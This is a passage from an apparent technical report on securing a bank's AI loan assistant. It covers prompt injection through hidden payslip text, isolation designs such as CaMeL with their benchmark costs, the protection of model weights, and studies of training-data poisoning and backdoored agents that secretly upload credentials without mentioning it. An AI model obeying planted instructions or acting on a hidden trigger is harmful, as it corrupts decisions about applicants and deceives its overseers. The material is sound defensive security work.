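Suppose the model follows every instruction in a payslip's hidden text. It requests a score of 95, and "income verified" for all 300 open cases from the same broker.

The first version of the assistant can change any record. It enters the 95, then opens the 300 cases and marks each income as verified. Officers who handle those cases later see an entry in the bank's own system and have no particular reason to doubt it. The log shows 301 valid changes by a trusted account. Once somebody notices, the bank has to restore the old entries without losing the genuine changes officers have made since. ETSI recommends keeping a known good state to return to, but separating the genuine changes from the assistant's still takes time.

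The second version can add a draft to only one case, and the case number comes from the portal's queue, not from the model. It drafts a score of 95, but the database rejects its 300 other attempts. That many rejections within a minute are a good trigger for an alarm. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right.

This takes some of the officers' time. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 drafts a day take about 56 hours, or the working day of seven officers. The added time should be less than that because officers already decide every case. The second version still has one false score, which goes to an officer who may well accept it.

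### Approval for irreversible actions

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

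Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Its usage data support the same conclusion, though. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents. People seem to pay attention when a question is rare and concerns a whole decision.

The bank should therefore ask for approval only before steps that it cannot easily undo, such as releasing money or sending a refusal. The approval screen should show the payslip beside the income that the assistant extracted from it. ETSI's standard requires an organisation that counts human oversight as a risk control to back it with technical measures of this kind. A classifier could check the remaining actions, but it can also make mistakes. Even after improvements, Anthropic's classifier missed 7%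 of a set of synthetic attacks built to defeat it, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

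In the simplest design, the action selector, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. This blocks injection through the results but also removes much of the model's flexibility. Plan-then-execute lets the model see results, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. Hidden text in a calendar can then alter the body of an email but cannot make the system send a second one. To guard against hostile users, context minimisation turns a request into a database query and deletes the request before the model writes its answer.

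The other three designs isolate the reading of untrusted text. In map-reduce, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly constrained output, such as a number. Code or another model then combines these outputs. The dual LLM design has a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. Values pass between them as variables whose contents the privileged model cannot see. In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data.

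Their case study of a résumé-screening assistant closely resembles the bank's problem. A separate, isolated model processes each résumé and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and the ranking step receives only those fields. A dishonest candidate can still inflate their own entry but cannot discredit other candidates.

In the bank's case, an isolated model would return the employer, the monthly income and the pay date, and code would reject an income that isn't a number. Hidden text could still change €2,100 to €7,100, so the code should also compare the figure with the salary payments on the bank statement. The justification also has to come from the checked fields, since free text could pass on the hidden instruction. Officers would then lose useful remarks, such as a note that the income is seasonal.

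CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of code-then-execute. Suppose an officer asks whether the employer on a payslip matches the one on last year's application. The privileged model receives only the question and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches both documents, has the quarantined model extract the two names, and compares them. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the values against the bank's policy, which might forbid writing anything from an upload into the "income verified" field. Text hidden in a document can still falsify the employer's name, but it can't add a step to the program because the privileged model never reads the documents.

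*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox alone is not enough, because if it permits email, an injected instruction can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data came from.

The protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent pasted a summary of the data into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. If the bank splits its assistant into several agents, it needs the same separation at every handover.

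### What the designs cost

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with instructions planted in the data. Xu and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own design, CapLite, and three others. Progent checks each tool call against a list of privileges, IPIGuard follows a graph of calls planned in advance, and DRIFT checks calls against a planned sequence and a list of permitted values. In all three, the agent's own model writes the rules. CapLite instead uses ordinary code to derive the rules from the tools' descriptions. It fixes every write action before reading any data and rejects any recipient, amount or record that the user did not name.

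| Design and models | Task success without attack | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 16.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Progent, same models | 43.8% | 4.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| IPIGuard, same models | 40.1% | 3.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| DRIFT, same models | 35.7% | 1.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| CapLite, same models | 28.1% | 0% | Xu and colleagues |
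| CaMeL, same models | 24.9% | 0.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.5, several agents | 73.2% (86.6% without) | 0% (0% without) | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several agents | 42.3% (76.3% without) | 0.4% (24.6% without) | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

With the open-weight models, the designs that stopped nearly every attack also cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. Many of CaMeL's failures with these models occurred because the model wrote a program that would not run, which happened in 68% of attempts with one small model. Stronger models write better programs, which probably explains why task completion fell by only 13 points with GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining successful attacks but lowered task completion by a further 7 points with GPT-5.5 and 15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

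Strict rules about data flow also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent completed 83.7% of tasks with only AgentDojo's built-in defence. It completed 33.2% under FIDES, a system whose rules bar consequential actions once untrusted content is in the model's context, and 62.5% under a looser policy based on where each piece of data came from.

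CaMeL also adds delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task for CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least ten times as long as an undefended agent needed. At that speed, the bank's 10,000 applications would take about 460 hours of processing a day, which would require 20 copies of the system running around the clock. *CapLite* reports that its own design used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL.

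Two other results are worse. *ActGuard* (2026) ran CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on another benchmark, AgentDyn, where it stopped every attack but completed no tasks under attack. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command shell and found that neither clearly reduced attacks, although Progent cut task success by 64–75% on three of four models. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, but a design's guarantee may not hold when the design is rebuilt for a different kind of agent.

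These drawbacks mainly affect general-purpose agents, which have to plan each task afresh. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Loan scoring hardly needs this flexibility because every application goes through the same steps, so the bank's engineers can write the program once, by hand, and use the model only to read documents. Nobody knows in advance what officers will ask in the question box, so there the bank has to accept either a less capable assistant or one that can look things up but not change anything.

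### Protecting the weights

None of this stops an intruder from copying the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, gave developers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
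| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Some developers have since made commitments that can be compared with this scale. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended security at levels 2 to 4 for its models, depending on their dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protection with Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It included more than 100 controls, such as limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. Signatories to the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models state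 which attackers their security is meant to stop.

Nobody can yet reach level 5. RAND acknowledged this and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited that judgement in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. A company cannot credibly guarantee its weights against a top-priority operation by a major state. The lower levels are still worth implementing without delay, because they stop attackers who are far more common and include much of the groundwork for level 5.

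The bank needs less protection because anyone can download the original model, so a thief would gain only what the bank's training added. That may include traces of 500,000 customers' financial data. ETSI requires proportionate protection for weights that could be confidential, and level 3 seems a sensible aim for a bank.

A limit on outgoing data would suit the bank's assistant well, because it sends out perhaps 20 megabytes of scores and justifications a day, while its 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the bank capped the server's outgoing traffic at 100 megabytes a day, copying out the whole model would take 600 days. The cap would give much less protection if the bank had saved the results of its own training as a separate 200-megabyte file, which would take only two days to copy out. That file needs encryption and its own access rules, and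 so does every backup.

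## Governing training data, models and other components

Limiting what the assistant can do and who can copy it helps less if someone tampered with the model before the bank started using it. An attacker can do that through anything that goes into the system: the web text used to train the downloaded model, the model files, the 500,000 past applications, the loan officers' corrections that the bank saves for retraining, and the lending policy that the assistant searches. How strictly the bank has to control each of these depends partly on how much an attacker needs to plant.

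### How planted data gets in

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could alter one and found two ways to do it.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one can serve a different image from the one the curators saw. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calls this attack split-view poisoning. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 captioned images. In a trial on the researchers' own copy, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

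The other way, frontrunning, exploits the timetable on which Wikipedia copies its articles for public download. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The researchers estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expected blocks on mass editing to keep the real figure lower. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain attack, and found none.

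Both attacks need a dataset with known sources. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who simply posts comments across the web. In a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments that the authors planted in saved copies, and a standard set of quality filters then kept 5.5% of those pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

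0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages, which an automated commenting program could do. The experiment did not include posting on live sites, whose spam protection might lower the rate.

### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to work. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were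 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The two views give very different pictures of a large model:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
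| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the attack took 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Larger models are easier to poison if an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents in the training data, because their developers collect text from more places and the attacker needs no more documents than for a small model. If success depended on the percentage of malicious documents instead, larger models would be safer because nobody could plant enough of them.

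The backdoor in these 72 models, however, only made them produce nonsense when the trigger appeared. It did not make them leak data, obey harmful requests or take any action, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. There, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

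*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 are enough. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more usually succeeded. Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on chance, with success rates between 23% and 99.7% in four runs that differed only in their random seed.

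Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested something closer to a real attack. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared in the prompt. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. Souly's attack had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, so complicated behaviour probably takes more poison.

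The most effective documents in that study were also the hardest to filter. They stated the rule in plain prose, for instance in a note about a software fix. Imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour achieved only 3.2% in the same test.

Evidence on whether later training removes poison is mixed. Graf and colleagues used poisoning to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for one company over its rival by 19 percentage points. After ordinary instruction training, 2.6 points remained, and larger models generally kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. One possible reason is that instruction training exercises a model's general answers, including its preferences, but clean data never contains a secret trigger, so the training has no triggered responses to correct.

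Adding clean data to a training set can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with the name or the task, and the clean lists supply the contrast that ties it to the name. The effect is not universal, since a different model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. But a bank that tests each new batch by training a model on it separately could find nothing wrong and still get a backdoor from the combined data.

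Corrupted text can also do a cruder kind of harm by lowering a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage and found that it grows with the corrupted share of the data. Ruining a model takes much more corrupted data than planting a secret trigger, which needs little.

The bank can't infer from these thresholds whether the fraud ring's 200 loans would be enough. The planted loans are plausible records with an unusual employer, and they are meant to teach the model to give a higher score, which may be easier or harder to teach than German. The bank could find out by inventing several employers, planting 50, 100, 200 or 400 loans for each in a test copy of the full dataset, and checking the scores after training. One training pass takes 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take roughly 190 hours on a processor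 that performs 400 trillion a second, or about a day on eight.

### Inventory, sources and provenance

The bank can't protect components it has forgotten about, so it starts with an inventory. ETSI requires an inventory that includes the connections between assets. For the bank, the useful connections are which batches of data went into each version of the model and which versions are still running.

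The next steps are to check each source and then record its provenance. ETSI requires developers who use public data to document where it came from and how they obtained it, and recommends recording at least the page's address and the date and time. The standard's reason is that people usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. If a security researcher reports that a website served poisoned pages in March, a developer who recorded the dates can tell whether its copy is from March.

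| Component | Who could tamper with it | Check at the source | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | Anyone who can post on the web | Read the developer's documentation, if it exists | What the developer discloses, and what it does not |
| Downloaded model | Its publisher, or someone who took over the publisher's account | Confirm the publisher's identity and signature | Version, address, date, hash, test results |
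| Past applications | Applicants, brokers, staff | Compare employers and incomes with outside registers | Export date, exporter, cleaning steps, models trained |
| Officers' corrections | Loan officers, or anyone using their accounts | Get a second person to confirm | Officer, case, old and new value, reason |
| Lending policy | Staff who can edit the document store | Accept only the version that the credit department released | Version, approver, date in force |

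The top row is the weakest because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. The bank cannot check that data, so it has to rely on testing the model and limiting what it can do. ETSI allows an organisation to use a poorly documented component if the organisation justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls to reduce it, and shares the justification with end-users.

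### Hashes and signed manifests

A provenance record describes the file that the bank approved. To show that the file on the training server is the same one, the bank needs a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 hexadecimal characters. It turns "hello" into a value beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same value.

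A hash stored beside its file gives little protection, because an intruder who changes the file can replace the hash too. A signed manifest, which lists every file with its hash, solves this problem. The bank's data custodian signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

Suppose the custodian approves three files on Monday, and the training server recalculates their hashes on Friday. The values here are invented and shortened:

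| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on Friday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| applications.csv | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Unchanged |
| repayments.csv | a94f… | 03bd… | Changed, so training stops |
| base-model.safetensors | e250… | e250… | Unchanged |

If an intruder changes a single loan from "defaulted" to "repaid", the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. If the intruder also writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature is no longer valid. Removing a file leaves an entry without a file, and adding one leaves a file without an entry. The intruder could still restore last year's files together with last year's manifest, whose signature is valid, so the manifest needs a version number and the server must accept only the current version.

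All of this proves only that nobody has changed the files since the custodian signed them. The fraud ring's 200 loans were already in the case system by then, as real loans with real repayments, so the signature covers them too. The proof also depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign any file.

Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared an image dataset from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Some of the rest may have changed only because a website resized its pictures. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, yet six of the datasets in the study have adopted hashes. The bank avoids this problem because it stores its own copies.

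### Model files that run code

The bank has to worry that a model file could run hidden code as soon as it is loaded. Many Python models are saved in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include function calls, which Python runs while loading the file.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, removes this feature. The file begins with a list of the names, shapes and positions of the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers, and the loader has nothing to execute. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default limited what its pickle loader will accept. But *PickleBall*, a 2025 study by Andreas Kellas and colleagues, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

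Attackers have used this route. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. A year later, ReversingLabs found two that the site's scanner had missed because they were compressed in an unusual format. Protect AI, which scans the site's models, had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That figure is a poor measure of attacks because a scanner also flags risky functions that honest developers use. The bank should accept only safetensors files, refuse any custom code that comes with them, and first open new models on a machine without network access or credentials.

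Model signing addresses the risk that someone swaps or alters a model on its way to the user. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes all of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, as in the example above. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they supply to others.

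A safe file format and a valid signature don't protect users from a malicious publisher. In SilentCall, the publisher trains a backdoor into the model's weights, which file scanners don't inspect. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their poisoned models on 18 benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter versions scored about the same on average as the original. On held-out requests containing the trigger, the poisoned agents made the malicious call at least 99.6% of the time and never mentioned it in their replies.

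Three of the detection methods tested worked. A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but the malicious calls were all the same command. The second method, which requires access to the weights, makes the model's output more random than usual and checks for tool calls that nobody asked for. The third is realistic for a model repository but hardly for a bank, because it requires comparing the weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe.

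Further training weakens such a backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested backdoors that initially worked every time. After the victim fine-tuned the models on clean data, the backdoors still worked in 8% of cases on a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% on a 7-billion one and 7% on a 30-billion one, the size of the bank's. A version built to survive fine-tuning still worked in 37% of cases on the largest model. The bank's training on 500,000 applications may help, but the bank shouldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor. Narrow permissions are a better safeguard, since an assistant that can only draft one case can't upload credentials.

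### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so an organisation can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. For the loan assistant, the list would name the base model and its publisher, the bank's fine-tuned version, the datasets used to train it, the software libraries, and the hash of each file.

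Suppose the publisher announces that intruders had replaced version 2.1 of its model for three days in May. With a bill of materials, the bank can search for that version's hash across all its systems, including a forgotten pilot project in another department. The bill of materials is much less useful against poisoned web text, because the base model's training data will often be listed only as "not disclosed".

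### Access and cleaning

The person who adds data to the training set should not be the one who approves and signs it. ETSI also requires separate environments for development and training, and allows non-public training data only in those environments. Copying the 500,000 applications to an analyst's laptop or to the server that handles loan officers' queries would break that rule.

Random inspection is a poor way to find a small number of poisoned records. The 200 planted loans make up 0.04% of the records. A clerk who reads 1,000 random files has about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one, and needs to read about 7,500 for a 95% chance. Even a planted loan that the clerk did read would look like an ordinary loan repaid on time. Grouping the records by employer works much better, because 200 borrowers at a company that doesn't appear in the business register stand out. The bank should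 run similar checks for brokers, addresses and bank accounts, on both the combined dataset and each new batch.

User feedback also needs checking. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to feedback. If an officer raises a score from 40 to 85, the correction might reflect good judgement, a mistake or a bribe. The bank can store corrections separately until a second officer confirms them, and limit how many from any one officer go into each retraining.

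Retrieved documents can affect a model's output immediately, without any training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. Applicants' uploads and officers' notes should therefore never enter the index that holds the lending policy. Only the credit department should be able to release a policy document, and the search tool should check the document's signature before indexing it. ETSI also recommends logging changes to system prompts, which can alter every score, as a false policy can.

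### Retention and deletion

Security and privacy conflict over how long to keep training records. To trace poisoning, the bank wants to keep every record for as long as any model trained on it is running, but the GDPR allows the bank to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a legitimate purpose. ETSI recommends that developers document a retention time but doesn't specify one. A reasonable rule is to keep the full records while the model is in use and for a fixed period afterwards, then delete them and keep only the provenance entry for the batch. That entry should contain a hash of the whole file rather than hashes of individual names or account numbers, because anyone with a list of likely names can hash them all and look for matches.

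When the bank retires a model, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodian and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. Backups, test copies and the converted passages in a search index are easy to miss.

If a bank deletes an application from its training set, a model already trained on that application does not change. During training, each record slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later records change the same weights again. No single weight holds the applicant's income, so the bank has no specific weight to erase. The model may still give high scores to applicants who list a fictitious employer, or let an attacker work out that a particular person once applied. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

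The reliable remedy is to retrain from the base model without the record. This takes 190 processor-hours, so the bank could do it once a quarter for all of that quarter's deletions. Researchers have also developed "machine unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. It costs less than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the records no longer influence the model. The base model's developer has a harder problem, because retraining from scratch could cost millions. Retrieved documents are simpler to deal with. Removing a false policy from the index stops the assistant from finding it, but the scores it has already affected need correcting.

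### Data quality and data security

The fraud ring's records would pass most quality checks because they are complete, correctly formatted and accurate about the repayments, and only the employer is false. A perfectly preserved and signed file of loans from one wealthy district is secure, but a model trained on it may score everybody else badly. Good data governance has to catch both problems, and the main documents cover them unevenly.

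Article 10 of the AI Act is mostly about data quality, while Article 15 deals with poisoning. The European standards are split the same way, with CEN and CENELEC preparing prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed prEN 18284 as under development in July. The draft of prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, states in its introduction that it does not replace data governance requirements, so a provider that follows only one of the two standards will have a gap in its coverage.

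The published ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards defines measures of data quality, such as completeness and consistency, and describes how an organisation should manage them. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which recommends trusted sources, provenance tracking, hashes, digital signatures, encryption, access control and secure deletion. It also covers data drift, the gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate, which many people would call a quality problem rather than a security problem.

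| Document | Main demands on data | Protection against tampering | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Known origin; relevant and representative data; checks for bias and gaps | Left mainly to Article 15 | Law; applies to the bank from 2 December 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Separate draft, prEN 18282 | Draft; no presumption of conformity |
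| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Measures and management of data quality | Not its main purpose | Published; voluntary |
| *AI Data Security* | Trusted sources, provenance, protection throughout the data's life | Hashes, signatures, encryption, access control | Guidance |

The two aims can also conflict. A filter that removes unusual records may catch planted loans, but it may also remove the records of seasonal workers and people with several small jobs. The bank needs those records to score such people fairly, and their absence would be a gap under Article 10. The bank should therefore have someone look up the employer in each unusual record, and delete the record only if that check fails.

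## Logging what the system does

Provenance records show what went into the loan assistant. To find out why it gave a particular applicant a 95, the bank also needs a log of what the assistant did while running, with one event per entry. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the portal sends a refusal for a case that no loan officer opened, the missing step counts as an event, but the log will contain it only if someone has written a rule to detect it.

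### From an investigator's questions to the fields

Suppose an officer finds that a borrower's file shows a verified income of €7,100, but the bank statement shows a salary of €2,100. With the first version of the assistant, whose single account could change any case, the log might show only that this account changed the income field at 10:42. An investigator would also want to know who sent the application, which model and instructions were in use, what input the model had received, and whether anyone checked the result. The bank should write these questions down before the system goes into service, because it can't add missing fields to old log entries.

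The entry below comes from the second version, which can only draft a score for the current case. Hidden text on a payslip contained an instruction for the assistant to mark another applicant's income as verified, and the case system blocked the change. All values are invented.

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Time in UTC | 2026-11-17T10:42:09.318Z |
| Which entry is this, and what wrote it? | Number; recorder | 61,482; tool gateway |
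| What led to it? | Application; parent entry | 48213; entry 61,479, a model output |
| Who supplied the request? | User | Applicant, portal session 7f3a |
| Which agent acted, with what rights? | Agent; credential | Loan assistant; may draft in case 48213 until 10:50 |
| Which model was running? | Version; hash | 3.2; c81d… |
| Which standing instructions did it have? | System prompt version; hash | 14; 5b0e… |
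| What had it read? | Input | References to the form, payslip and bank statement, with hashes |
| Which documents had it found? | Retrieved sources | Lending policy, version 31, section 4.2 |
| What did it try to do? | Tool call | Set "income verified" to "yes" in case 47790 |
| What happened? | Result | Refused; credential does not cover case 47790 |
| Did a person step in? | Human intervention | None so far |
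| How serious is it? | Event code; severity | Refused write; high |
| Has anyone altered the entry? | Previous hash; own hash | 91aa…; 4d7c… |

The parent field lets an investigator work backwards. Entry 61,479 is the output in which the model requested the change, and its parent is the step that read the payslip. Without these links, the investigator would know only that the events happened at about the same time and would have to guess which caused which.

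The model file's hash in the log entry should match the one in the signed manifest, because someone could have replaced the file and kept the version name. CEN's draft includes this kind of check in its definition of traceability for the AI Act. Under that definition, an authority or the provider must be able to confirm from the automatic logs that the system was running as the version put on the market and within its intended purpose.

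The log's input field can refer to the payslip in the case archive, but the bank also has to keep the text that the model received. The software that converts images into text found a line in white type in the payslip's margin, which looks blank to a clerk who opens the original.

One application produces about 15 entries: one for its arrival, three for the uploads, two each for the policy search and the credit lookup (request and result), three for calls to the model, two for the draft and its acceptance by the case system, and two when an officer opens the case and decides. Ordinary logs are still needed alongside the assistant's log. If someone used an officer's stolen password, for example, the evidence will be in the login server's records. CFCS, Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security, has published a guide to the systems whose logs incident responders typically need, and suggests that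 organisations also use it to set requirements for suppliers.

### What should trigger an entry

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, covers logging in AI systems. The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in November 2025 sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups.

| Group | Triggers in the draft | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of information to or from users | A payslip lists a monthly income of €900,000 |
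| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift | The average score for seasonal workers falls by 12 points in a month |
| Human oversight | Interventions by people | An officer changes a score from 40 to 85 |

Attacks appear in two of the groups. Presumably, one group covers signs that the running software detects on its own, such as a refused write, and the other covers the findings of a separate detector.

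The draft leaves the choice of events mostly to the organisation, which must base it on risk and explain its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also justify the precision of the timestamps and describe what the system does when the log runs out of memory. Logging can become more detailed when needed, for example during a cyberattack. The draft's introduction states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of prEN 18229-1, accordingly has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

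Under the ISO draft, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft requires logs to capture error codes and messages, their severity and impact, the operation that failed, and any retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery.

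Those details are useful when something breaks, but a successful prompt injection may not produce an error. The model reads the payslip and returns a score of 95 in the correct format, and the case system accepts it. A bank that recorded full details only for errors would have almost no record of the one hidden instruction that worked, despite detailed records of the 99 that failed. It should therefore record every consequential action in full, whether or not anything seemed wrong.

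### Traceability levels and the state of the two standards

Under CEN's European draft, how much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider must compare each hazardous situation it has identified with a table of traceability levels, in which certain characteristics bring additional requirements. The first such characteristic is irreversible harm, for which the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they may never get another chance to buy the house they wanted, so the bank should assume that this requirement applies.

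The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. A threat to the system itself is a hazard only if it is a source of such harm. Theft of the bank's model weights might not qualify, unless the thief could recover customers' data from them. The draft includes "changes in security status" in its examples of events, but a bank that worked only from its list of hazards could fail to log events that its security staff need.

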